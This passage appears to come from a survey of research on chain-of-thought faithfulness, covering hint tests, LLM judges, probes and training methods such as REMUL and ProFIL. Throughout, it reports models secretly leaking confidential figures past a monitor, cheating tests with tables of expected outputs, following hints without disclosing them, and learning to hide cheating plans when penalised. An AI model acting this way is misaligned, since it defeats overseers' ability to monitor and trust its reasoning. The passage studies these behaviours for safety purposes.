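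Some of the other differences had little to do with what Astra disclosed. With a monitor that saw only actions and final outputs, Astra scored higher than Sol. In two tests, it did so because its answers more often cited the hint or opinion. In another, both models secretly passed on confidential figures, and Astra scored higher because it hid them less cleverly. OpenAI also traced several differences to mistakes by the monitor. A monitorability score therefore depends on the monitor as well as on what the model writes.

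The system card also provides evidence on the necessity argument. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in text, the model could still do far more than earlier models. The card cites evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task Astra can handle this way may have grown about tenfold. This continues the pattern Lanham and colleagues found in 2023, when larger models relied less on their traces. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. The argument still seems to hold for tasks that require a trace, though there are now fewer of them.

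Changes in architecture could shrink that group further. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation per written token. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. OpenAI doubts that architecture explains Astra's greater ability to control what its trace looks like.

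### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The percentages in these studies measure different things, so they can't be combined into one estimate of how often traces are faithful. A cue test counts only questions where the model switched to the planted answer, truncation tests include every question, and the iGSM figure covers only correct answers. Cue tests also give very different results depending on the cue, as the gap between the professor's opinion and the black squares showed.

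Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, split faithfulness into three properties. With P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer, they are:

- **Sufficiency.** The trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
- **Completeness.** Once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
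- **Necessity.** Changing the trace changes the answer.

A trace can have any of these properties without the others. Trace D is sufficient, since anyone who reads it can predict 40, but it isn't necessary if the model would have copied the hint without it. A cue test checks whether a trace is incomplete, while truncation mostly tests whether it is necessary.

Jia and colleagues compared two reasoning models on graduate-level science questions with hints. When the hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged its influence 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B did so 54.3% of the time. Both rates are far above the rate of under 20% in the summary of Anthropic's study, which used different models, questions and hints. The researchers also measured how much each model's answer probabilities shifted when they blocked its access to its reasoning trace. By this measure, Qwen depended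 less on its trace, even though it acknowledged hints more often. Jia and colleagues conclude that the measure is biased. It may be, but they also describe admitting a hint and depending on the trace as separate properties, so the same model need not do better on both.

The disagreement persists when researchers try to improve the scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) examined two kinds of faithfulness test, one that alters the written trace and one that removes a step's content from the model's parameters. It trained models to do better on one kind and checked whether they also did better on the other. The two were related but asymmetric, so a gain on one does not reliably indicate a gain on the other.

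## Whether a judge can recognise unfaithful or badly justified reasoning

Trace D, whose answer came from a hint, has the same text as trace A, so a judge that reads only the text can't tell them apart. If the judge samples its output, its verdicts may differ, but only by chance. Solving the problem first protects a judge against convincing wrong answers, but it doesn't help here because D's answer is right.

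Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, apply the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, to judges in general. Processing cannot recover a distinction that the input doesn't contain, so a more capable judge would be no better at telling A from D. Suppose that three in ten traces with this exact text came from a copied hint. A judge would be right most often by calling all of them faithful, which would make it right 70% of the time, but it would never catch a copied answer.

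Real traces are seldom identical, though. Those that follow a hint may differ on average from those that don't, for instance by skipping a step the model never worked out, and such differences can give a judge some evidence of whether a trace followed a hint.

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, had GPT-4o-mini rate 1,303 traces that human annotators had labelled faithful or unfaithful. Its AUC for telling the two apart was 0.78. But 69% of the traces labelled unfaithful had wrong answers, so knowing only which answers were wrong would give an AUC of 0.70. The judge's AUC was 0.83 among traces with right answers and 0.68 among those with wrong answers.

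Even these figures may overstate the judge's ability. If the annotators worked mainly from the written traces, their labels record what looks unfaithful to a careful reader, and Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings applies. A judge could agree with such labels without detecting what caused the answers.

### Running the policy again

Comparing the policy's answers with and without the hint removes the limit because it provides evidence that isn't in the trace. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) calls an answer "motivated" if the model chooses the hinted option only when the hint is present, and "aligned" if it chooses that option either way.

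This comparison shows whether the hint changed the answer, which isn't quite the same as whether the model used it. D's model may have copied 40 from the hint even though it could have reached 40 by itself, and its answer would then be "aligned".

A single comparison can also mislead because sampled answers vary. Angdembay and colleagues collected problems that a model got wrong without a hint and right with one. When they ran these problems once more without the hint, 59% of the new answers were correct, so the model could often have reached the answer unaided.

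In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without. They chose 40 questions on which a hint towards a wrong option made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to pick that option. For each question, they took one trace that followed the hint without mentioning it, moved its opening sentences into a prompt with no hint, and sampled 100 continuations.

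As more of the trace was moved, the model gave the hinted answer more often, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. This difference is visible across many samples, but a judge reading one trace can't tell that a "Wait" is missing.

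Researchers can also give the judge the result of the comparison. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the judges' instructions state that the prompt contained a hint and that the model changed its answer to match, so the judges only have to decide whether the trace reveals the hint's influence. This is much easier, but not trivial. On a similar task, Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with human annotators 80% of the time.

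### Looking at activations

Activations are another source of evidence. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to separate motivated from aligned answers in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using only traces that didn't mention the hint. For comparison, GPT-5-nano made the same judgement from the prompt, the trace, the answer and an explanation of how the hint worked. Probes applied at the end of the trace outperformed GPT-5-nano for all three models. Probes applied before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano with the whole trace.

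The probes had an unfair advantage because they had trained on thousands of labelled examples and GPT-5-nano had not. Angdembay and colleagues partly addressed this by training a text classifier on the same labels as their own probes. Its AUCs for two models were 0.61 and 0.75, compared with 0.75 and 0.84 for the probes. Activations seem to add information beyond the text, although a stronger text classifier might have narrowed the gap.

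A probe is not a general detector of unfaithfulness, however. Angdembay and colleagues trained probes on human-labelled traces with right answers and tested them on traces with wrong answers, and also did the reverse. In both cases, the probes did no better than chance, within the margin of error. To use a probe, developers would also need access to the policy's weights, as they would for the method in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), which compares the written trace with evidence of the model's internal computation.

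### Whether each step follows

A judge is better placed to assess justification than faithfulness, because the steps are in the text. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested this with 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems. The solutions had a median of 13 steps, and human annotators had marked every step as correct.

A language model rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it still sounded natural but no longer followed from the steps before it. One rewrite changed "5! = 120" to "4! = 24", which is true but isn't the fact required at that point. The other steps stayed the same. Mittal and Arike tested justification, although they call this a test of faithfulness. Their labels record whether a step follows, and they did not examine what led any model to its answer.

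Mittal and Arike gave three judges, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, two tests. In the single-step test, the judge read the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In the whole-solution test, it read the full solution and either named the first step that didn't follow or reported no error. They repeated both tests on the original solutions to count false alarms.

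| Judge | Single step: altered steps caught | Single step: false alarms | Whole solution: altered solutions flagged | Whole solution: false alarms | Whole solution: exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps, but it also rejected nearly three in ten good ones. The false alarms on whole solutions are more worrying, since every judge reported an error in at least 40% of error-free solutions.

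A judge with more steps to check should wrongly reject sound solutions more often. If o4-mini had an independent 10.4% chance of wrongly rejecting each good step, it would find fault with 76% of sound 13-step solutions. The measured rate of 40.4% is well below that, but still high enough to discard many good candidates. The judge's instructions may be partly responsible. As published, they include the solution's steps but apparently not the problem, so a judge could reject a sound step because it relied on a fact from the problem.

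False alarms would also help explain why the judges had trouble locating errors. All three tended to name a step before the altered one, which would happen if they sometimes rejected a good step and stopped there. When they reported an error, the step they named was within two steps of the altered one 76–81% of the time.

The judges were better at catching errors in symbols than errors in words. In the single-step test, o4-mini caught 93–95% of rewrites that changed only a number or an operator, but 81% of 37 rewrites that restructured more of the sentence. The altered steps it accepted contained fewer mathematical symbols on average. Trace B's mistake is the harder kind to catch, because its arithmetic is right but the reason it gives in words for averaging the speeds is wrong.

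### Whether any steps are missing

Mittal and Arike also deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle of each solution and asked the judges to score completeness from 0 to 4. They got reference scores by giving GPT-4.1 the original solution and a list of the deleted steps.

| Middle steps deleted | Reference score | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
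| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

Deleting 70% of the middle steps removes nearly half of a typical solution, yet the judges still gave such solutions an average score of about 3, which means that most of the relevant steps are present. The judges were also poor at ranking solutions by completeness. Among solutions with the same share of steps deleted, the rank correlation between a judge's scores and the reference scores never exceeded 0.33.

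A model produced the reference scores, which may be too low because a list of deleted steps draws attention to what is missing. A capable reader may not need every routine line of algebra either. But the judges' scores barely changed when the deletions rose from 10% to 30%, which suggests that the judges treated coherent solutions as complete. A judge like that could easily give full marks to trace C's unexplained rule.

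All three judges date from 2025, and Mittal and Arike tried only one set of instructions per task. Newer judges may well do better, so the exact error rates matter less than the finding that a judge can catch most errors and still assess sound solutions poorly.

### What a judge must be shown

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that altering agents' reasoning text, while keeping their actions and observations fixed, raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90% across 800 records of web tasks. A judge should therefore check a trace's claims against observable evidence, such as the result of running a program or the final state of a web page, rather than accept the trace's account of success.

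Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho measured how much such evidence helps. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system answered that the passages it had retrieved didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

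Three judges assessed 1,100 human-labelled claims, with and without the source document. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims caught and the share of good ones accepted, was 57–59% without the document and 78–80% with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document all three scored within about 2 points of one another, a difference that chance could explain.

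More context did not always make the judge more accurate. In a test on news summaries, giving the judge the article raised its balanced accuracy from 57% to 77%, but adding a correct reference summary lowered it to 62%. The judge began to reject accurate sentences, probably because the reference summary didn't mention the same facts. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer. But many different proofs can be correct, as with summaries, so a judge that compares every candidate with one reference proof might mark down valid alternatives.

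Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each fault reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and hardly affected how many errors it found. A judge of reasoning could similarly cite the premise or earlier step that a faulty step contradicts, though Kumar and colleagues didn't test this on derivations.

Feedback from a judge that lacks the relevant evidence can also make answers worse. Small models initially met 84% of the checkable requirements in a set of instructions. After revising their answers using criticism from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, they met 70%. They met 87% when told only to revise, and 88% with criticism from a judge that had seen the instructions.

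Showing the judge the task doesn't guarantee useful criticism, however, because the judge must also be able to use that information. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 88% to 86% after revision guided by Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the judge had seen the problems. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, accuracy rose by about 6 points.

### What a search system can ask of a judge

Developers of a search system can have the judge check whether each step follows, provided they have measured how often it accepts bad steps and rejects good ones. They can measure this by inserting errors into verified solutions to the kind of problem they care about, as Mittal and Arike did. They should give the judge the full problem and any evidence that the steps rely on.

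The reliability of a favourable verdict depends on the share of candidates that are sound. In the whole-solution test, o4-mini passed 59.6% of sound solutions and 5.8% of altered ones. If half the candidates were sound, about 91% of those it passed would be sound. If only one in ten were sound, the figure would be 53%. Rejecting some sound solutions would matter little in a pool with many of them, but if there were only one, the judge would have a 40% chance of rejecting it.

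A judge can also score solutions for missing steps, but current evidence supports using these scores only to decide which solutions need a closer check. Asking the judge to name the missing inference would at least give the system something specific to verify.

Checking faithfulness requires a different procedure. Developers can run each problem in a sample many times, with and without hints, and estimate how often the policy's traces omit what determined the answer. That estimate describes the policy as a whole, so a search can't use it to rank trace A above trace D.

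## Search and training that aim at faithfulness directly

Developers can try to make traces faithful from the start instead of detecting unfaithful ones afterwards. They can design a search so that the answer has to come through the written steps, or train a policy so that its traces influence its answers more and reveal more of what shaped those answers. Most methods of either kind are presented as improving faithfulness, although some are evaluated on something closer to good justification.

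### Building an answer from accepted steps

*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) splits each reasoning step between two models. One selects statements from the problem and from earlier steps. The other derives a new statement from that selection alone, without seeing the question. For the average-speed problem, it might receive the two travel times and derive a total of three hours. A beam search explores different sequences of steps. NLProofS (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) writes proofs in ordinary language. A separate verifier scores whether each conclusion follows from its premises, and the system searches for the proof with the best overall score.

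Splitting the steps this way gives some faithfulness by construction. A model that is given only two travel times can't copy 40 from a hint elsewhere in the prompt. But the model that selects the premises is given more, so a hint could still affect its selection, and the trace wouldn't show this.

*Drift* (Li, Yan and He, 2025) uses two other models to guide a policy as it writes an answer and an explanation, without changing the policy's parameters. For the answer, a classifier trained for the task picks a label, such as a mark from 0 to 3 for a student's response to a biology question, and the system removes the other labels from the policy's vocabulary. The policy then writes several explanations in parallel. A second model, trained on text from the subject, scores them token by token, and the system returns the one with the highest average score.

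To measure faithfulness, Li and colleagues change the input and check whether the explanation changes too. When the input is a student's answer, they delete the clause most closely related to the original explanation and measure how much less the new explanation resembles that clause. For other tasks, they change a word and count how often the new word appears in the explanation.

With Llama 3 8B as the policy, average accuracy over seven datasets rose from 42% to 74%, and the faithfulness score rose from 0.050 to 0.112. But the subject-trained model alone also had a faithfulness score of 0.112, with 69% accuracy, and the classifier alone had 87% accuracy. Only 100 examples came from each dataset.

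A bigger problem is that the explanation is written after the label. The classifier largely determines the label, and the models that shape the explanation have no access to the classifier's reasons. Li and colleagues therefore measure whether explanations are sensitive to the input, which may help make them well-justified, but not whether they reflect how the label came about.

### PACS: searching for short explanations

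*Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal logic solver to tie the answer more closely to the steps. Its method, PACS, handles true-or-false questions that the stated premises can't settle without a common-sense assumption, such as "professors are teachers". People can reasonably disagree about such assumptions, so PACS builds several lines of reasoning from different assumptions and takes a majority vote on the conclusion.

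A language model proposes each step in words and translates it into logic. The solver then counts the combinations of true and false that remain possible for the variables in the problem. The search prefers steps that give a low score:

score = m × (v − b) + 1

Here m is the number of remaining combinations, v is the number of variables, and b is the number of variables whose truth is already settled. If a problem has four variables, one of them settled, and six combinations remain, the score is 6 × 3 + 1 = 19. A step that settles another variable and leaves three combinations lowers the score to 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. A step that only restates a premise leaves it at 19. A digression that adds an unrelated variable doubles the number of combinations and raises the score to 12 × 4 + 1 = 49. The search can therefore avoid repetition and digression without a judge model, provided the translation into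 logic is right.

Cotnareanu and colleagues tested PACS on a version of FOLIO, a set of logic problems, in which annotators had changed some terms so that solving a problem required an unstated assumption. With Llama 3 8B, PACS's paths averaged 4.6 steps, compared with 6.7 for the baseline, a beam search that scored steps by how new and informative their wording was. PACS was also more accurate, at 82% compared with 74%, and its paths were more varied. It failed to find any path to the right answer on 3% of problems, compared with 16% for the beam search. On CosmosQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions, PACS's paths were again shorter, but both methods were 82% accurate. The model made more translation mistakes on those questions.

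PACS is mainly a way to get better-justified reasoning. The solver can work out what follows from a set of assumptions, but not why the model proposed them. PACS doesn't guarantee valid reasoning either. The design has the solver check whether a path has settled the question, but in the implementation as described, a path ends when the language model writes a final answer, which may not follow from the steps.

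Cotnareanu and colleagues also call the model's unguided reasoning unfaithful, because on one example problem the scores changed in much the same way along right and wrong paths. That is evidence of poor planning, but it doesn't show what caused the answers.

### REMUL: reasoning that other models can continue

When a solver or program computes the answer from the written steps, the answer depends on those steps, but many problems are hard to express in a formal language. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the solver with other language models. Its training method, REMUL, rewards a policy when those models can continue its reasoning from partway through and reach the same answer.

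The policy writes a trace and an answer. The system cuts the trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and gives each shortened trace to three "listener" models, which continue it without seeing the policy's answer. The policy earns one point for each continuation that reaches the policy's answer, up to nine points, and GRPO makes high-scoring traces more likely. This reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. In a separate stage, the researchers fine-tune the policy on correct answers. They compute the training loss only on the answer's tokens, so this stage doesn't directly train the policy to reason differently.

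Traces A and D, which have the same text, would each earn all nine points if every listener went on to reach 40. Even trace B might do well if the listeners accepted its averaging. The reward therefore measures whether the text leads other models to the answer, which has more to do with clarity than with faithfulness. Sivakumaran and colleagues also tested faithfulness separately, using a cue test and Lanham and colleagues' tests of truncation and added mistakes.

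The table gives averages over four reasoning benchmarks for Qwen3-14B. In the last two columns, a higher score (AOC) means the answer depends more on the trace.

| Training | Accuracy | Hints cited | AOC, truncation | AOC, added mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reward for listener agreement | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Reward for correct answers | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
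| Both rewards added together | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reward for citing hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.73 |

Rewarding agreement alone improved all three measures of faithfulness but lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Rewarding correct answers did the opposite. Adding the two rewards together lowered both accuracy and hint citation below the untrained model's, and the correctness part of the reward stopped improving during training. The weighting may partly explain this, because the formula as printed adds only 3 points for a correct answer, compared with up to 9 for agreement. REMUL avoids the conflict by training for the two goals in separate stages.

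REMUL improves modestly on the untrained model, by about 2 points in accuracy and 2.5 points in hint-citation rate. A second model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, improved by similar amounts. One of the four benchmarks has only 120 questions, and the citation rate counts only those on which the hint changed the answer, so the 2.6-point gain there amounts to at most three questions. The researchers also detected citations by searching for particular words, which is a crude test.

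A policy could have won the listeners' agreement by stating its answer in the first few lines. That would have made the later reasoning unnecessary and lowered the truncation score. The score rose on average, so this probably wasn't the main effect.

Variety among the listeners seems to matter. With three copies of the original policy as listeners, hint citation rose by less than 1 point on each of the two benchmarks, compared with nearly 3 points for the mixed group. Copies of one model may fill gaps in its reasoning the same way, so the policy has less need to write the missing steps down.

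REMUL also reduced backtracking words such as "Wait" from an average of 4.2 per trace to 3.8. Sivakumaran and colleagues suggest that heavy backtracking may indicate unfaithfulness, because the model explores paths that don't contribute to its answer. But if the model did explore a wrong path, a faithful trace should include it. "Wait" was also rarer in Macar and colleagues' hinted traces, so less backtracking can indicate undisclosed influence.

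### ProFIL: cutting what comes after the answer is settled

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, try to remove what they call "reasoning theater", the text a model writes after its answer is already settled. They run a truncation test on each trace, forcing an answer after every step. The commitment point is the first step after which this forced answer is correct:

c = min { t : the forced answer after step t is correct }

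If a trace has eight steps and the forced answer is first correct after step 3, the last five steps count as theater.

Forcing an answer after every step would take a lot of compute during training, so Parekh and Goyal use these labels to train a probe on the original model's activations. They then freeze the probe and a copy of that model. During GRPO, the frozen copy processes each trace the policy generates, and the probe estimates how much of the trace is theater. If the average estimate reaches a threshold, the trace loses its reward and has an advantage of zero.

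Suppose the policy writes four correct traces. Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from them, because their rewards are equal. If the filter catches two, the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the two traces that pass each get an advantage of +1. The policy learns to write more like those two, although the update doesn't directly lower the probability of the filtered ones.

The table compares ProFIL with ordinary GRPO. Theater is the share of traces that the probe flags or, for tool use, the average share of planning blocks that it flags.

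| Task | Test problems | Theater, GRPO → ProFIL | Final accuracy, GRPO → ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 500 | 0.6% → 0% | 77.8% → 83.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 131 | 26.7% → 7.6% | 21.4% → 18.3% |
| Tool use | 68 | 52.7% → 46.8% | 52.9% → 55.9% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 500 | 1.6% → 0.8% | 62.4% → 62.4% |

The reduction of about 100% that Parekh and Goyal report on GSM8K amounts to three traces. LiveCodeBench provides better evidence, with 25 fewer flagged traces, though final accuracy there fell by four problems. Their main results instead give the highest accuracy reached during training, which was 37% with ProFIL and 30% without it. They trained each version only once, so either difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

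GPT-4.1's ratings, made without access to the probe's scores, also support the reduction in theater. It rated 73% of ProFIL's LiveCodeBench traces as faithful, compared with 49% for ordinary GRPO. Shorter text alone doesn't explain the reduction, since a length penalty produced the shortest traces on LiveCodeBench but raised the share flagged as theater to 37.4%.

Training against a probe could teach a policy to evade it. ProFIL limits this because the probe reads the frozen copy's activations, so the policy can change the probe's score only by changing the text. Parekh and Goyal ran new forced-answer tests and report that the probe still separated theater from other reasoning perfectly (AUC 1.0). This result is reassuring, though it is slightly odd that the probe scored higher than the 0.93 from its original held-out test.

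ProFIL measures only "temporal" faithfulness, whether the model keeps writing after the right answer can be recovered. It doesn't measure justification. Parekh and Goyal acknowledge that a short, invalid proof can be faithful in their sense, and trace C could pass because it stops as soon as it has 40. ProFIL also doesn't establish what caused the answer. In trace D, the hint makes 40 available almost at once, so most of the derivation would count as theater, and removing it would leave a shorter trace that still didn't mention the hint.

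Like a penalty on steps that make no progress, the filter may discourage useful checks. A step that corrects a wrong answer comes before the commitment point, so the filter doesn't affect it, but a step that confirms a right answer counts as theater.

### Changing the update instead of the reward

Most methods that train for faithfulness change the reward. Hase and Potts (2026), for example, reward traces that help a second model predict what the policy would do if its input changed. Unlike a judge's ranking of the text, this reward could penalise trace D, because a reader of D would wrongly predict that the policy would still answer 40 if the hint changed to 45.

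Jia and colleagues leave the reward alone and change how the policy learns from it. In ordinary GRPO, if following a hint often earns a reward, the update can strengthen a direct link from the hint to the answer, and the trace need not mention it. They tested four ways to discourage this:

- **Update mask.** When the system computes the update, the answer's tokens can't draw directly on the prompt.
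- **Gradient mask.** The answer's tokens can still draw on the prompt, but the update can't strengthen those connections.
- **CoT Gradient.** Only the trace's tokens contribute directly to changes in the parameters.
- **FACT.** The system disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt during the update, which makes the prompt a less reliable basis for the answer.

In the first experiment, a small Gemma model learned arithmetic from problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them. All four changes made the hint's value appear in the trace much more often, and CoT Gradient also clearly improved accuracy on problems with wrong hints. But a trace counted as mentioning the hint if it contained the hinted number, so it would have counted even if the model presented that number as its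 own result.

In the second experiment, models had to repair faulty programs and earned rewards for passing visible tests. They learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. With ordinary training, the table almost never appeared in the trace. With CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, it appeared far more often, but the models still cheated, and the gradient mask didn't help. The table was visible in the final program anyway, so the result is more useful as evidence that the trace now carried the information that determined the answer.

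In the third experiment, the researchers tested whether the effect carried over to new situations by training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without hints, then adding wrong hints at test time. CoT Gradient matched ordinary training on problems without hints, and both models followed wrong hints at similar rates. Among traces that followed a hint, acknowledgement of the hint became less common as ordinary training went on, but explicit acknowledgement held steady with CoT Gradient.

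Of the three training methods, this one tries most directly to make traces reflect what leads to the answer. It doesn't aim at justification, and a trace that openly copies a hint is faithful but badly justified. Jia and colleagues also caution that their measures of information flow are diagnostics, not conclusive tests of causation.

### Counter-evidence from models that read images

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They call a trace faithful if its conclusion matches the final answer. Traces A to D would all pass this test, so it measures neither faithfulness in the stronger sense nor justification. But a trace that fails it, for example by concluding that the answer is 45 when the model then answers 40, can't be a full account of how the model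 reached its answer.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on counting and spatial problems, mainly rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose, but faithfulness as judged by another model generally fell. They then added a caption or the beginning of a reasoning trace to 40% of the training prompts. Half of these additions were correct and half were misleading. The model became better at resisting misleading captions, but faithfulness still declined.

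Next, the researchers gave credit only when the answer was correct and the trace agreed with it. This helped keep traces and answers consistent. But when they combined this reward with the added captions and openings, training collapsed onto a shortcut. The model learned to follow the correct additions, which gave it a right answer and a matching trace with little need to examine the image. It did not learn to tell correct additions from misleading ones. Results also varied widely between training runs, sometimes by more than the effect of changing the training data.

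Perfect consistency between a model's trace and its answer also has a drawback. Among the existing models that Zhao and colleagues tested, those that best resisted a false start to their reasoning were also the most inconsistent. They often gave the right answer after a trace that argued for a wrong one. Making such a model follow its trace would make its reasoning easier to interpret but its answers worse. The same trade-off applies to REMUL's test with added mistakes, where a higher score means that a mistake in the trace harms the answer more. The trade-off matters less if a judge can catch the mistake first.

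### Whether to optimize the trace at all

Many researchers think developers shouldn't reward or penalise a model's chain of thought. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues found that penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it while the bad behaviour continues. If cheating on a test still earns a reward, the model can avoid the penalty by leaving its plan to cheat out of the chain of thought, which then looks better but is less useful to a monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

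Hiding the trace from graders removes one incentive to conceal but doesn't ensure that the trace stays faithful. Rewarding only correct answers lowered all three of REMUL's average measures of faithfulness, and Jia and colleagues found that it taught models to follow hints without mentioning them.

*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict: When Can We Safely Optimize Chain-of-Thought?* (Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) treats the danger as conditional. The three terms in its title can be used to sort cases by how a reward for the trace relates to the reward for the outcome. Baker and colleagues' case is a conflict, because the outcome reward favours cheating and the trace reward penalises writing about it. ProFIL's filter is closer to orthogonal, since text written after the answer is settled should have little effect on correctness. A reward for valid steps may be aligned with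 correctness, because valid steps help a model reach the right answer.

However, it may be hard to tell in advance which case applies. REMUL's combined reward for clear reasoning and correct answers improved neither accuracy nor hint citation, although the two goals sound compatible. Training for one measure can also make others worse. The policy trained to cite hints cited them 12.5 points more often, but its answers depended less on its traces and its accuracy fell by 5 points.

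Changing the update seems the safest of these approaches, because no judge scores the trace for the policy to fool. But in Jia and colleagues' experiments, nothing penalised a model for revealing that it had cheated. If developers used those disclosures to punish cheating during training, they would bring back the incentive to hide it. The experiments also used easily recognised shortcuts and models with at most 12 billion parameters.

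### Ranking traces without training on the ranking

Baker and colleagues' result is about training. It doesn't apply to a search in which a judge only ranks the policy's traces, because the policy can't learn to hide anything from that judge.

The search can still hide information from the user. Suppose a policy follows a hint and mentions it in 80% of its traces, and the judge ranks traces that omit it above traces that mention it. Among 16 independent traces, the chance that at least one omits the hint is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%, so the system would nearly always return a trace that hid the hint's influence. The policy would still mention the hint 80% of the time, which a developer could discover by reading the rejected traces.

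If the developer trains the policy on the same ranking, traces that omit the hint become more common in every sample, including among the rejected traces. Fine-tuning on the winning traces has a similar effect, even without a reward or a reinforcement learning algorithm. A ranking used only at inference can therefore become a training signal if developers later train on the results of the search.

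Developers who want well-justified solutions could instead grade only the finished solution, not the reasoning before it. This suits tasks such as proofs, where the solution has to contain the full argument. The same network writes both, so training on the proof could still change the reasoning. Developers could check for this by running cue tests before and after training.
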